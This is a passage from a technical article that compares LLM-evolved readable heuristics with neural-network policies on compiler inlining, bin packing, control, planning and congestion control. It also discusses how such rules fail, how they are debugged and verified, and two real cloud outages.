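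In simulation, replacing the network with the formula also increased stalling. The average stall rate was 0.8% higher, and the 95th percentile, which reflects the sessions with the most stalls, was 8.9% higher. An operator who looked only at the average would have missed the larger increase.

The network was still useful for finding the formula. When Mao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a linear policy directly, it did no better than the existing rule, perhaps because the training method does not easily find good solutions with so few parameters. This fits Tegmark and Omohundro's view that a network is needed to learn a policy but not to run it, at least when the policy has so few inputs. For a simple rule with a fixed form, Mao and colleagues consider searching directly for good parameter values more practical than reinforcement learning. They expect a network to be more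 useful with richer inputs, such as the viewer's region or the content of the video, which engineers cannot easily build into a heuristic.

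## Evolved code and neural networks compared on the same task

Facebook's video-quality formula was copied from a neural network, so it doesn't show whether a search for code would have found an equally good rule without the network. LLVM, the open-source compiler toolkit behind the C++ compiler clang, allows a more direct test. A neural network has made one of LLVM's decisions in some Google products for years, and Google researchers have since evolved readable code for the same decision and measured both on the same programs.

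### How copying code can shrink a program

The decision is whether to inline a function call, which means replacing the call with a copy of the called function's code. Inlining removes the instructions that pass the arguments, jump to the function and return. It also lets the compiler simplify the copy for the arguments that this particular caller passes.

Suppose a function has 30 instructions and each call to it takes another 5. If a program calls it from ten places, the function and the calls take 80 instructions, while ten full copies would take 300. But if constant arguments let the compiler cut each copy to 2 instructions, the copies take only 20. With a single call, inlining saves 5 instructions even without simplification, because the compiler can usually delete the original function.

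Inlining decisions also affect one another. *MLGO* (Qian and Trofin, 2022) gives the example of a function that calls a second, which calls a third. The program shrinks only if the compiler inlines both calls. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the best combination of decisions for every program, so compilers rely on heuristics.

### The network in the compiler

MLGO is Google's framework for replacing LLVM's heuristics with neural networks. For each function call, the compiler computes a list of numbers, such as how many places call the function, and the network outputs yes or no on whether to inline the call. Google trained the network by reinforcement learning. The compiler repeatedly compiled code with the current network and logged each decision and the resulting code size. A training program then used the logs to adjust the network's weights.

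A tool then turns the trained network into machine code, which engineers build into the compiler. As with Borg's lifetime model, the network doesn't need a separate server, and the compiler doesn't need a machine-learning library to run it.

Qian and Trofin trained the network on 30,000 modules, the units that a compiler processes separately. The network made other software 3–7% smaller. It made Fuchsia, a Google operating system, 6.3% smaller. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), the slides for a conference talk, lists Chrome on phones, Fuchsia and Google's search app for Android as software that uses the network.

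### How Magellan evolves a rule

Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Magellan*, used AlphaEvolve to write a replacement in C++. Their system, also called Magellan, splits the work between a language model and an automatic tuner:

1. The language model writes a template, which contains the rule's logic but leaves its constants as adjustable settings.
2. Magellan rebuilds the compiler with the new rule, compiles a large program and measures the result.
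3. The tuner tries other values for the constants while the logic stays the same.
4. The best score and its constants go back to AlphaEvolve, which chooses templates to modify next.

Magellan can try new constants quickly because it doesn't have to rebuild the compiler. With the tuner, the search passed a 5% size reduction in about five hours and 100 samples. The share of samples that failed fell from over 65% to 13%, partly because each template that compiles now contributes ten samples to the count.

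LLVM checks that inlining a call is legal before it runs the rule, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the compiler's output is correct whatever the rule returns. Their conclusion assumes that the rule only reads the program. But one version of Magellan gives the rule direct access to the compiler's copy of the program, and C++ code, unlike a network, could alter that copy.

### The results for size

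Chen and colleagues tried two versions on an internal Google search application. Each search started from a rule that never inlines anything and ran for a day and a half without the tuner.

| What the rule can use | Size reduction compared with LLVM's hand-written rule |
|---|---|
| The 38 numbers that LLVM computes for the network | 4.27% |
| The call itself, and any LLVM function for examining the program around it | 5.23% |

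The version with 38 numbers improved quickly and then stalled, while the version with full access started badly but kept improving. Almost a fifth of the larger reduction came with full access.

Chen and colleagues print an evolved rule for size. It uses a weighted instruction count, in which calls and branches count as 3, memory accesses and floating-point arithmetic mostly as 2, and most other instructions as 1. When the programmer has asked for small code, the rule inlines a function in any of these cases:

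- It has fewer than 10 instructions.
- The program uses it only once, and it has at most 150 instructions.
- It never accesses memory and its weighted count is below 150, or it only reads memory and its weighted count is below 75.
- Its weighted count is below a threshold of 5, plus 7 for each argument and another 10 for each constant one, with a few adjustments.

For a call with two arguments, one of them constant, the threshold is 5 + 14 + 10 = 29. This fits how inlining works, because constants let the compiler simplify the inlined code, and a function with a single use can be deleted after it is inlined.

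Chen and colleagues describe the 7 points as a bonus for arguments whose type exactly matches what the function expects. But the rule stops immediately if LLVM cannot identify the called function, and the documentation with LLVM's *InlineAdvisor.cpp* indicates that LLVM identifies it only if the types match, so every ordinary argument earns the bonus. The 7 points probably help because inlining removes the instructions needed to pass each argument.

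The comparison with the network covered more than ten of Google's production programs. The evolved rule reduced their size by 8.79% on average, while the network reduced it by 8.52%, and the evolved rule did better on most of the programs. At those averages, a program that would otherwise take 100 MB would take about 91.2 MB with the evolved rule and 91.5 MB with the network.

### Is the comparison fair?

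Chen and colleagues did not retrain the network, which was about two years old. They scored the evolved rules on the size of the finished program, whereas the network's designers had scored it on the instructions in separately compiled modules. The version of Magellan that did best also had information that the network never received. A rule limited to the network's 38 numbers would have made a cleaner comparison, but Chen and colleagues compare that rule only with the hand-written one.

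A newer network shows how much the inputs can matter. The proposal *[RFC] Enhancing MLGO Inlining with IR2Vec Embeddings* describes two networks trained in the same way, one on the usual numbers and one that also received embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, learned from a large body of code, that summarizes what a piece of code contains. This is how large four programs were with each method:

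| Program | Hand-written rule | Network | Network with embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google program 1 | 139.9 MB | 135.6 MB | 135.6 MB |
| Google program 2 | 802.6 MB | 794.2 MB | 779.5 MB |
| clang | 123.4 MB | 121.3 MB | 119.2 MB |
| opt, an LLVM tool | 105.8 MB | 107.9 MB | 103.7 MB |

The ordinary network made opt larger than the hand-written rule did. With embeddings, each program's instruction section was 0.85–3.82% smaller than with the ordinary network. In the program with the 0.85% reduction, the whole file stayed the same size, so a search scored on the size of the finished program, like Magellan's, would have scored both versions equally.

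On the other three programs, the embeddings saved at least 1.7% of the total size, several times Magellan's lead over the old network. If those savings carried over to Magellan's test programs, the newer network would beat the evolved rule. But the four programs were compiled with different settings, and nobody has published a direct comparison of the two.

The search budgets are hard to compare too. *Enhancing MLGO Inlining with IR2Vec Embeddings* (VenkataKeerthy, 2025) reports about 20 million training steps on 50,000 modules for the newer network. Magellan needed only hundreds of samples, but each one involved building a large program. Its rule also did well on programs from other fields, though it was evolved on a single application.

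On the comp.compilers newsgroup, Derek (2026), in *Re*, objected that the Magellan results have no error bars and that the language model only selects tuning parameters. Repeated measurements of size give the same result, so error bars here would mainly show how much results differ between searches. Without those figures, and with the code ahead by 0.27 points, it is safer to say that the code matched the network than that it beat it. The second objection doesn't fit the size rule, because the language model also chose what the rule considers, such as whether a function only reads memory.

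Chen and colleagues write that it is unclear which properties, if any, make evolved code competitive with neural networks. A fair test would give both methods the same inputs, the same scoring method and a similar amount of computing time.

### Speed, registers and code layout

Inlining for speed proved much harder. A program's speed varies from run to run, and measuring it means running the program as well as compiling it. Chen and colleagues used clang as the test program and LLVM's hand-written rule as the baseline:

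| Language model | Starting rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never inline | 2.4% slower after 60 rounds |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Never inline | No faster after 100 rounds, about a week |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro's best rule | 0.61% faster |

They conclude that a good starting point let the newer model get past the barrier. That is plausible, but some of the difference could be luck, because they describe only one search of each kind and their earlier slides report a search that ended just 0.2% slower than the baseline.

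The printed speed rule has ten tuned constants. Two of them, the basic size limit and the multiplier for frequently executed calls, ended at the highest value the tuner was allowed to try, so higher values may work better. A third, a penalty for functions that call themselves, has no effect because the code around the rule already rejects those calls.

There is no network to compare with this rule. According to Chen and colleagues, networks in LLVM had beaten the hand-written rule for speed only on very small test programs, and without the other optimizations that Google uses. They also say in their slides that the effect of a decision on data-center performance is too difficult to model for training a network. If so, Magellan's advantage here is that it can learn from a few hundred slow, noisy measurements. This advantage comes from the search and would be just as useful if the resulting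 code were unreadable.

Magellan did less well on register allocation, where the compiler decides which values to keep in registers, the few storage slots that a processor's instructions can use directly. Magellan evolved the priority rule that sets the order in which LLVM processes values. On a large search workload, the result improved from 0.55% worse than the hand-written rule to 0.15% worse. The final rule gives every value the same priority, which makes it very easy to read and suggests that the elaborate hand-written rule achieves very little in this setting.

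MLGO's network for register allocation let some of Google's large applications handle 0.3–1.5% more queries per second. But the network decides what to remove when the registers are full rather than setting priorities, so this doesn't show that a network would set them better.

*AI-PROPELLER* (Mamatha Ananda, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applied Magellan to code layout, the order in which a program's instructions are stored in memory. A processor fetches instructions faster if those that run one after another are stored close together. The existing rule rearranges instructions only within each function, while the evolved one can put part of a function next to the part of another function that calls it. Clang ran 1.6% faster and Google Search 0.23% faster with the evolved rule than with the existing one. When the researchers forced each function back into one piece, most of the gain on clang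 disappeared.

Derek's complaint about tuning fits this case better. The evolved rule differs from the old one in three constants and in how it sorts the pieces. The constants found for clang made no difference to Google Search, and the gain there came only after the tuner found new ones. Again, the researchers did not compare the rule with a network.

### Has anyone adopted the evolved rules?

The 2025 slides describe the size rule as "production ready", and the talk's abstract (LLVM, 2025) mentions plans to contribute the evolved rules to LLVM. A week after the talk, Chen (2025) proposed an "evolution" mode for inlining in *Add EvolutionInlineAdvisor*. The proposed code consisted of the legality checks and a placeholder for a rule. It did not include the evolved size rule, and it inlined nothing by default.

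The development source for LLVM 24 has no such mode. It offers the hand-written rule, two modes for neural networks, and a way to plug in other code. Both network modes can already use embeddings.

Google could still be using an evolved rule in its own version of the compiler. In their May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues report compiler optimizations that made software nearly 9% smaller. These probably come from Magellan, because the figure is close to Magellan's 8.79% and the acknowledgments include Hongzheng Chen and Mircea Trofin, who worked on Magellan. But Novikov and colleagues don't say that Google deployed the rule, and Mamatha Ananda and colleagues don't say that it deployed theirs.

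The network is running in several products, but there is no public evidence that the evolved inlining rule is running in any. This is surprising if readable code is easier to deploy. One likely reason is that Google had already built the network into the compiler, and replacing it would save only another 0.3% or so. Readable code should have a larger advantage for a decision that has no network yet, since engineers would not have to build one into the compiler.

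### Landing a spacecraft

Outside compilers, *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared evolved code with a neural network on LunarLander, a simple simulation in which a controller must land a spacecraft on a pad. At each step, the controller receives eight numbers for the craft's position, motion, tilt and whether each leg is touching the ground, then fires one of three engines or does nothing. The researchers trained the network with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement-learning method. Each method used about a million simulated steps.

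| | Evolved program | PPO network |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 59 lines | about 10,000 weights |
| Average score | 143.6 | 214 |
| Attempts that scored at least 200 | 70% | 60% |

The program has separate rules for high, middle and low altitudes. Near the ground, for example, it fires the main engine whenever the craft is falling faster than 0.2 units. An engineer could change that limit without retraining anything.

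Guo and colleagues count a landing as successful if it scores at least 200. They argue that the evolved program is more reliable than the network where safety matters, because it succeeded more often even though its average score was only 67% of the network's. But their figures suggest otherwise, because the program's failures were severe. The 70% of attempts that scored at least 200 contribute at least 140 points to the program's average of 143.6, so the other 30% averaged at most 12 points each, provided that both figures come from the same attempts. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that evolved programs tend to either succeed clearly or fail completely.

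The lead in successful landings is also weak evidence. During the search, each program's score came from ten attempts, and if the final test was the same size, the lead is a single landing. Guo and colleagues give no range for the winning program. With a smaller budget, the same method succeeded in 40% of attempts, and its scores varied widely between runs. PPO ran with its default settings, so a tuned network might have done better.

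### Planning

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal, such as completing a set of deliveries. Its heuristic estimates how far each situation is from the goal, and the planner explores the most promising situations first. A bad estimate can waste time but cannot produce an invalid plan, because the planner only takes allowed actions.

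In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) evolved C++ heuristics meant to work on any planning problem. They evolved the heuristics on 100 problems of ten kinds and tested them on 720 problems of eight other kinds, with a 30-minute limit for each. The best evolved heuristic solved 368 problems, and the best of 19 hand-written ones solved 352. Gestrin and Seipp used the test results to choose which evolved heuristics to highlight, which slightly favors the evolved heuristics in this comparison.

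Gestrin and Seipp did not run a neural heuristic, though people often expect code to beat a network on this kind of task. They say most neural heuristics work only on the kind of problem they were trained on and typically need a graphics processor. Code has an advantage here because the planner computes a new estimate for every situation it reaches, so a slower heuristic has to be much more accurate to solve as many problems in the same time.

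The winning heuristic was a variation on FF, a well-known hand-written one. The search started from a heuristic that gives no guidance, and the prompts did not mention FF, so the language models must have learned it from their training data. Training data may help such a search less when nobody has published a good rule for the task.

### Where a short program may not be enough

Among these tests, inlining for size is the only production task on which readable code has matched a deployed network. On LunarLander, the code succeeded slightly more often than the network, possibly by chance, but the code's average score was much lower. The evolved rules for planning, code layout and inlining for speed have beaten hand-written rules but have not been compared with a network.

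In all these tasks, the rule's inputs are quantities that already mean something, such as a function's length or a spacecraft's height. A camera image instead consists of perhaps a million brightness values, and you can tell almost nothing about the picture from a single one. No known short program matches a neural network at recognizing objects in photographs, transcribing speech, or judging what a paragraph means. Guo and colleagues tested only eight inputs and list tasks with many more as an open question.

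Embeddings can cause a similar problem inside a compiler. An evolved rule that takes them as inputs could still be short, but an engineer reading it would not know what a large value for the twelfth number in an embedding means.

Engineers can also combine a learned predictor with a readable rule, as Google does in Borg. For example, a network could estimate an obstacle's distance and speed from a camera image, and a rule could use those estimates to decide whether to brake, though its decisions would be only as reliable as the estimates.

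## How each kind of rule fails and how the fault is found

An evolved rule and a neural network can score about the same on a benchmark but fail differently in production. Readable code should help most when an engineer has to find the fault.

### Crashes, silent losses, jumps and loops

Some faults leave the host system without a usable answer. Code can divide by zero, as the Borg function would for a job that requests no memory, or fail on a line that no test ran. An ordinary feed-forward network rarely crashes, but if one of its inputs is "not a number", that value usually spreads through every layer to the output. No score counts as higher than "not a number", so if a scheduler starts with the first machine's score and looks for a higher one, it never replaces an invalid first score and gives the first machine the job. A crash usually gives the operator an error message and a line number.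 With an invalid number, an engineer has to use the logged inputs to find where it first appeared.

In a silent loss, the rule keeps returning valid decisions, but they get worse. The usual cause is distribution shift, since the constants in the code, like a network's weights, were fitted to older data. The operator sees no error, only a gradual rise in a measure such as stranded memory, and may not notice even that without a comparison. Engineers trace the loss by running an older rule on the same inputs and checking which jobs or machines account for the difference.

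Decisions can also jump at a threshold. c12 will put an item of 40 into a bin with 47 units free, but never into one with 48, because it avoids leaving gaps of 8 to 21 units. A network's scores usually change gradually, but its decisions still jump because the host system picks the highest score, and a small change in input can change which option scores highest. In both cases the operator sees nearly identical jobs treated differently. An engineer can read c12's thresholds in the source, but has to find a network's by changing an input in small steps until the decision changes.

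A rule's decisions can change its later inputs. Every placement a scheduler makes changes the free space available for the next one, and a congestion-control rule measures delays that its own traffic helps cause. Each decision may look reasonable on its own, so engineers have to replay a whole sequence to find the fault.

In *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (2025), Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis traced a fault in BBRv3, a hand-written rule. When two transfers shared a link with a large buffer, the second sometimes got far less than half the bandwidth. This happened when the second started just after the first had paused to measure the delay. The second could not get much bandwidth at first, so it underestimated the link's capacity and kept sending too slowly.

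They learned less about Orca, which uses a neural network to adjust a hand-written rule. Orca's designers had explained why it should share bandwidth fairly, but in many tests one transfer got more than twice as much as the other. The tests cast doubt on that explanation but didn't provide a better one. Mazilu and colleagues warn that patterns in a neural network's behavior support only plausible explanations.

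### The bin-packing rules on unfamiliar data

The FunSearch rules show how large a silent loss can be. c12 loses to Best Fit on short sequences, even with the kind of data it was evolved on. c14 was evolved on item sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution with shape 3.0 and scale 45. Herrmann and Pallez found that when the shape was 7.0 and the scale 75, c14 did too badly to fit on their graph.

*Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart) tested five evolved and five hand-written rules on 6,064 sequences from 12 collections. Best Fit used an average of 5.85% more bins than the lower bound. c14 averaged 113.21% more than the same bound and came last in every collection.

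c12 merely lost its advantage. It came second overall, close to Best Fit in most collections, but won none outright. Its code suggests why. The thresholds are fixed numbers of units, and nine of the 12 collections have bins of 1,000 units or more, where gaps of 8 to 21 units should rarely come up. Without such gaps or a very tight fit, c12 picks the first bin in the list that has room, which makes it First Fit.

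The researchers also retuned the constants in the evolved rules, which changed their average results by 2.5% at most. But they tuned each rule on five sequences like those it had evolved on, so they didn't test whether constants fitted to the new data would have helped. Tuning can also make a rule worse. On sequences of 1,000 uniform items, it raised c12's excess from 2.47% to 5.16%, about the same as First Fit's 5.23%.

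An engineer can calculate in advance how many extra bins Herrmann and Pallez's two-threshold rule will use on some inputs. With their settings for the uniform data, bins hold 150 units and the rule avoids leaving 6 to 23 units. If 3,150 items of size 1 arrive, the rule fills each bin until 24 units are left, then opens a new one because another item would leave 23. Each bin therefore gets 126 items, and the rule uses 25 bins when 21 would be enough. The ratio of bins used to bins needed is c/(c − b), where *c* is the capacity of 150 and *b* is the threshold of 24.

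Herrmann and Pallez give this ratio as the rule's worst case, but their argument shows only that the loss can get this large. Tracing their printed code reveals a worse input, a long run of items that all have size 70. Two of these in one bin would leave a gap of 10, which the rule avoids, so it gives each item its own bin and uses twice as many bins as necessary. c12 does the same, while Best Fit packs the items in pairs. Size 70 is well within the range both rules were designed for. A long run of identical items is very unlikely when sizes are random, but a data-center user could easily submit hundreds of identical jobs.

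### Several rules instead of one

One remedy is to evolve a set of rules that make up for each other's weaknesses. *EoH-S* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a set of ten by starting with the rule that has the best average, then repeatedly adding the one that most improves the set's best results on individual sequences. It evolves the set on Weibull data with bins of 100 units and tests it with larger bins. The table shows the average excess over the lower bound.

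| Items and bin size | Best Fit | FunSearch's published rule | Ten best rules from new FunSearch runs | EoH-S set of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, bins of 200 | 2.20% | 8.27% | 2.00% | 1.13% |
| 1,000 items, bins of 500 | 1.24% | 61.69% | 1.24% | 1.24% |
| 10,000 items, bins of 200 | 1.54% | 1.20% | 1.23% | 0.14% |
| 10,000 items, bins of 500 | 0.50% | 12.11% | 0.38% | 0.10% |

The published rule can beat Best Fit with bins of capacity 200 and do far worse than Best Fit with bins of capacity 500, so one successful test on new data is weak evidence that the rule will work on other data.

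The results for the sets count only the best of the ten rules on each sequence. A packer that must place items as they arrive would have to select a rule in advance, and Liu and colleagues leave how to do that to future work. A set is easier to use when all the inputs are known before the decision. A network operator, for example, can run several routing rules on the current traffic and keep the best result.

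### Evolved programs that are slow or use too much memory

Tests of decision quality can miss other faults. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AIChilles*, built a tool that looks for valid inputs on which an evolved program does worse than the human-written program it started from. They applied it to 30 evolved programs for five tasks, including scheduling and load balancing, and found 49 weaknesses:

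- 25 cases of much longer running time;
- 11 of much higher memory use;
- 7 crashes or invalid results;
- 6 of worse decisions.

One task was to assign AI models to graphics processors. The original 45-line program checked each processor once per model placed. One evolved version, with 66 lines, compared every processor with all the others, so with ten times as many processors, each placement took about a hundred times as long instead of ten. Another, with 456 lines, tried many complete assignments and improved each by moving and swapping models. Both evolved versions scored higher than the original on the benchmark but could produce worse assignments than it did on other workloads.

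Zhou and colleagues found these problems in the source by hand before they built the tool, so readability did help. They automated the search because evolution produces programs faster than people can inspect them. When they penalized weaknesses during evolution, the final programs avoided them, but the benchmark gains shrank. In some cases the best robust program was close to the human original.

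### Learned policies away from their training data

Networks have had similar trouble outside the simulator. Puffer is a public website that streams live television and randomly assigns each session a method for choosing video quality. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers et al., 2019) reports results from 458,801 streams. Pensieve, a policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, had beaten older methods in its designers' tests. On Puffer, its video stalled 0.17% of the time, compared with 0.19% for a simple rule based on how much video is buffered, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its picture quality was lower, at 16.5 decibels against 16.8. This comparison is a little unfair to Pensieve, which was trained to maximize bitrate rather than the quality measure used on Puffer.

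The best method overall, Fugu, used a neural network only to predict how long each piece of video would take to download, and left the decision to an ordinary planning algorithm. Its video stalled 0.12% of the time and had a quality of 16.9 decibels. Yan and colleagues had trained it on data from Puffer itself. When they trained the same design on an emulated network, it did far worse on the real internet than any other method, so using a neural network only as a predictor did not protect Fugu from unrepresentative training data.

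Puffer also shows why a drop in performance can go unnoticed for a long time. Yan and colleagues calculate that it takes about two years of streamed video to reliably detect a 15% difference in performance between two methods. A large company collects that much quickly, but a small service may never collect enough to notice the drop.

Age alone did not make Fugu fail. *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (2024) reports that, over almost three years, retraining Fugu every day improved picture quality by only 0.17% and reduced stalling by 4.17% compared with a version trained in February 2019.

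In congestion control, Mazilu and colleagues linked poor performance to the limits of the training data. The learned rule Astraea, trained on connections with round-trip delays of 10 to 140 milliseconds, shared bandwidth fairly in that range but less fairly between 160 and 200 milliseconds. Another learned rule, Sage, kept raising and lowering its sending rate when conditions were outside its training range. All the learned rules they tested had trouble when bandwidth and delay changed during a transfer.

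Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, reached a conclusion more favorable to learned rules. They trained an adversary to vary a link's bandwidth in whatever way hurt each rule most. Two learned rules, Orca and Canopy, lost 12% and 7% of their bandwidth use, while four hand-written rules lost between 17% and 30%. The learned rules reacted faster and more precisely to the changes. However, these tests normally kept the link's delay fixed at 10 milliseconds, so a rule that did well in them could still do badly under changing delays, which were one of the main problems in the tests by Mazilu and colleagues.

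The hand-written rule TCP LP had the worst result, which Chen and colleagues traced to its cautious design of backing off at early signs of congestion. They trained Orca further on the adversary's bandwidth patterns, which raised its bandwidth use under attack from 85.5% to 91.7% and changed its normal performance by less than 1%. An engineer with enough examples of a failure can therefore repair a network without understanding its weights. None of these studies tested evolved code.

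### Searching for the worst input

Engineers can search for a bad input instead of waiting for one to occur. *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) describes MetaOpt, a tool for this search. The user describes a heuristic and the best possible method as mathematical constraints. MetaOpt combines them into one problem, and a standard solver looks for the input with the largest gap between their results.

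One example is a rule that Microsoft uses to route traffic between data centers. It sends every small demand along its shortest path, then optimizes the rest. Suppose that the links from data center 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 can each carry 100 units, and that a longer route from 1 to 3 can carry 50. Customers want to send 50 units from 1 to 3, 100 from 1 to 2, and 100 from 2 to 3. The rule sends the 50 units through 2, which leaves room for only 50 units of each larger demand, so the network carries 150 units. If the rule had sent the 50 units along the longer route, the network could have carried all 250.

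On a large network, MetaOpt found a gap of 33.9% of total capacity. In the inputs it found, the rule did badly when small demands had long shortest paths. Namyar and colleagues therefore applied the shortcut only to short paths, which made the gap 12.5 times smaller.

It isn't always this easy to find the cause of a failure from a single bad input. *Towards Safer Heuristics With XPlain* (2024) gives a bad input that MetaOpt found for First Fit. Four items take up 1%, 49%, 51% and 51% of a bin. First Fit puts the first two together and needs three bins, although two would be enough. An engineer still has to work out which other inputs cause the same problem, and XPlain is meant to help with that.

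MetaOpt's users have to rewrite a heuristic as mathematics, which is hard for a long program. *Heuristic Analysis from Source Code via Symbolic-Guided Optimization* (Karimi, Kakarla and colleagues, 2026) introduces MetaEase, which avoids this step by analyzing the source code directly. Such a tool can analyze code whether or not a person would find it easy to read.

The bad inputs can also guide the search for a better rule. Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, gave a language model inputs on which Microsoft's routing rule did badly, explanations of what went wrong, and suggestions for fixing it. They also evolved separate rules for different kinds of traffic. Worst-case performance was about 28 times better than FunSearch's, though on a single routing problem.

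### Proving that a network behaves

Verification tools for neural networks try to prove that a property holds for every input in a given range. Many networks are built from units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Consider a tiny network with one input *u*, between 0 and 1, and two such units:

h₁ = max(0, u − 0.5)

h₂ = max(0, 0.5 − u)

score = h₁ + h₂

A quick check finds the range of each unit separately. Each is at most 0.5, so the score can't exceed 1. This bound is correct but higher than necessary, because the two units are never positive together. An exact check treats the two cases separately. If *u* is at least 0.5, only h₁ can be positive, and otherwise only h₂ can. The score therefore never exceeds 0.5.

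Each additional hidden unit can double the number of cases. A network with 20 hidden units, like the one in YouTube's cache, has at most about a million cases, which a computer can check. If a network has thousands of units, a verifier has to rule out most cases without examining them, and it may run out of time.

Someone also has to write down the property to prove. "More free memory never lowers the score" is easy to state, but it would be the wrong requirement for Borg, whose evolved function sometimes breaks it for a good reason. Proving "placements stay good all day" also requires a model of the jobs that will arrive. Canopy's training included verification, which may be one reason it lost less than Orca in the *CCLab* tests.

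The same approach works for code. *A Performance Verification Methodology for Resource Allocation Heuristics* (2023) uses a solver to choose every task's behavior, within limits that keep the worst case realistic. *Formal Performance and Compile Time Guarantees for Compiler Optimization Heuristics* (Nikil V., 2026) proposes proving that compiler rules finish within a bounded number of steps and produce reasonably fast programs, with inlining as the first example.

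Certifying a rule statistically requires neither its source code nor its weights. Karimi and colleagues evolved rules to do well on their worst 5% of results, then tested each final rule against the old one on about 28,000 new workloads. They could certify with 99% confidence that 24 of 35 rules improved on the old rule both on average and over the worst 5%. To do this, they also had to work out a limit on how much worse than the old rule each new one could ever be.

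| Method | What a successful result establishes |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | How the rule did on those workloads |
| Worst-input search | The rule can do at least this badly |
| Statistical certificate | The rule is very probably better than the old one on workloads of the same kind |
| Verification | The stated property holds for every input in the stated range |

The certificate no longer applies after a distribution shift, which is often when an operator most needs one.

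### A new machine type arrives

A hypothetical incident shows where readable code saves time. A data center whose machines have 64 cores and 256 GB of memory adds a new type with 64 cores and 512 GB. A week later, an alarm goes off because stranded memory is rising.

The first steps are the same for both kinds of rule. The operator breaks the figures down by machine type and finds that all the stranded memory is on the new machines. The scheduler switches to Best Fit for those machines, and an engineer replays a bad placement from the logs. The job needed 2 cores and 8 GB, and the scheduler chose an empty new machine over an empty old one.

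Suppose the rule is Borg's evolved function. The engineer calculates its terms for the new machine. The term y/x, which compares the job's memory per core with the machine's, should be 4/8, or 0.5, but it comes out as 1. The function must therefore be receiving either half the true free memory or twice the true number of free cores. The logs show 128 free cores, which is twice the true number. The program that reports free cores to the scoring function counts each core of the new machines twice because each can run two threads. The filter uses a correct count from another source.

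The wrong count gives the new machine a score of −2.03, which ranks it above the old machine at −2.06. Its score would be −2.55 with the right count, and the old machine would rank higher. Because of the mistake, the new machine gets jobs that need 4 GB per core, and 32 of them use up all its cores while half its memory is still free.

If the rule is a neural network with the same four inputs, the engineer sees only that the new machine scored higher. The engineer could find the 128 cores just as quickly by comparing the logged inputs with the machine's specifications, but can't tell from the score where to look. The engineer could also change one input at a time and might find that halving the free cores reverses the choice.

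The engineer corrects the count and leaves both rules as they are. For the evolved function, the engineer can calculate the new ranking straight away. The network's training data may not have included a machine with 8 GB per core, so the engineer has to test the network with the corrected inputs and may have to retrain it. If somebody had already retrained the network or retuned the function's constants on data with the wrong count, either rule might now compensate for the error, and correcting the count would then cause a new fault.

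If the rule itself had been at fault, an engineer could have added a weight to the formula in minutes. But the weight would have affected placements on every machine, so the edited formula would have needed the same simulator tests and gradual release as a retrained network.

### Two outages in ordinary code

On June 12, 2025, many Google Cloud services failed worldwide because of a program that checks whether requests are allowed and within their quotas. According to Google's incident report, engineers had added a new quota check two weeks earlier and released it region by region. The new code ran only for a kind of policy that did not exist yet, so the gradual release never tested it. On June 12, a policy with blank fields reached every region within seconds. The code had no error handling for blank fields, so the program crashed everywhere.

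Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty code in all regions within 40. Recovery in one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because the restarting programs all queried the same database at once and overloaded it.

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, had an outage in November 2025 that involved a machine-learning model. The model estimates whether each request comes from a bot, using inputs listed in a feature file. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the company's chief executive, Matthew Prince, explains that a change to database permissions put duplicate entries in the file, doubling its size. The file then exceeded the loading code's limit of 200 features, and the code crashed.

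Engineers took much longer to find this fault. Cloudflare produced a new file every five minutes, and at first only some of the files were bad, so the network repeatedly failed and recovered. The team suspected an attack. The failures began at about 11:20 UTC, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. For customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software, the same bad file caused no crash but silently gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also blocked genuine visitors.

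Both faults were in ordinary, readable code, and the immediate cause of each outage was that the code handled bad data inadequately or not at all. Readability didn't prevent either outage, though it may have helped Google's engineers find the cause in 10 minutes. Cloudflare's engineers struggled to work out which part of a large system to read. Two outages are too few to show how often either kind of rule fails, and neither company had to debug a neural network's decisions.

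The Cloudflare outage counts against learned models in one respect, because the model needed a separate file that could go wrong even though its weights were fine. An evolved rule built into a scheduler needs no such file, but it still depends on data from other programs. Bad data can reach every region long before a gradual release of new code would, as happened with Google's blank policy.

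## Keeping a rule working as workloads and systems change

A rule with no faults can still go out of date, because new programs, processors and versions of the host system change which decisions are best. Engineers can then edit the rule by hand, retune its constants or run the search again. With a neural network, they normally retrain it.

### Four ways to update a rule

Suppose a company starts compiling its programs for a new processor where function calls take up less space. Inlining a call now saves less space, so the size rule that Magellan evolved for LLVM inlines too much.

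To fix this by hand, an engineer finds the responsible part of the rule, changes it, rebuilds the compiler and measures the size of several large programs. After a colleague reviews the edit, the company releases it gradually, like any other change to the compiler. The edit itself takes minutes if the engineer knows which line to change.

The effect of changing a number in a rule isn't always obvious, even in a short program. The size rule that Chen and colleagues print raises its size limit by 80 for a function that the program uses only once. Lowering that 80 would change almost nothing, because an earlier line already accepts such functions if they have at most 150 instructions, and longer ones rarely qualify even with the higher limit.

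The rule also lowers the limit by 5 for a function with more than five blocks of code. Raising this penalty to 6 would break the rule when the programmer has asked for small code. The limit then starts at 5, and the variable that stores it cannot hold a negative number, so subtracting 6 makes it wrap round to 4,294,967,295. The rule would then inline any function with more than five blocks, no arguments and more than one use, however large it was. The compiled programs would still work, so engineers would discover the mistake only by measuring the programs' size.

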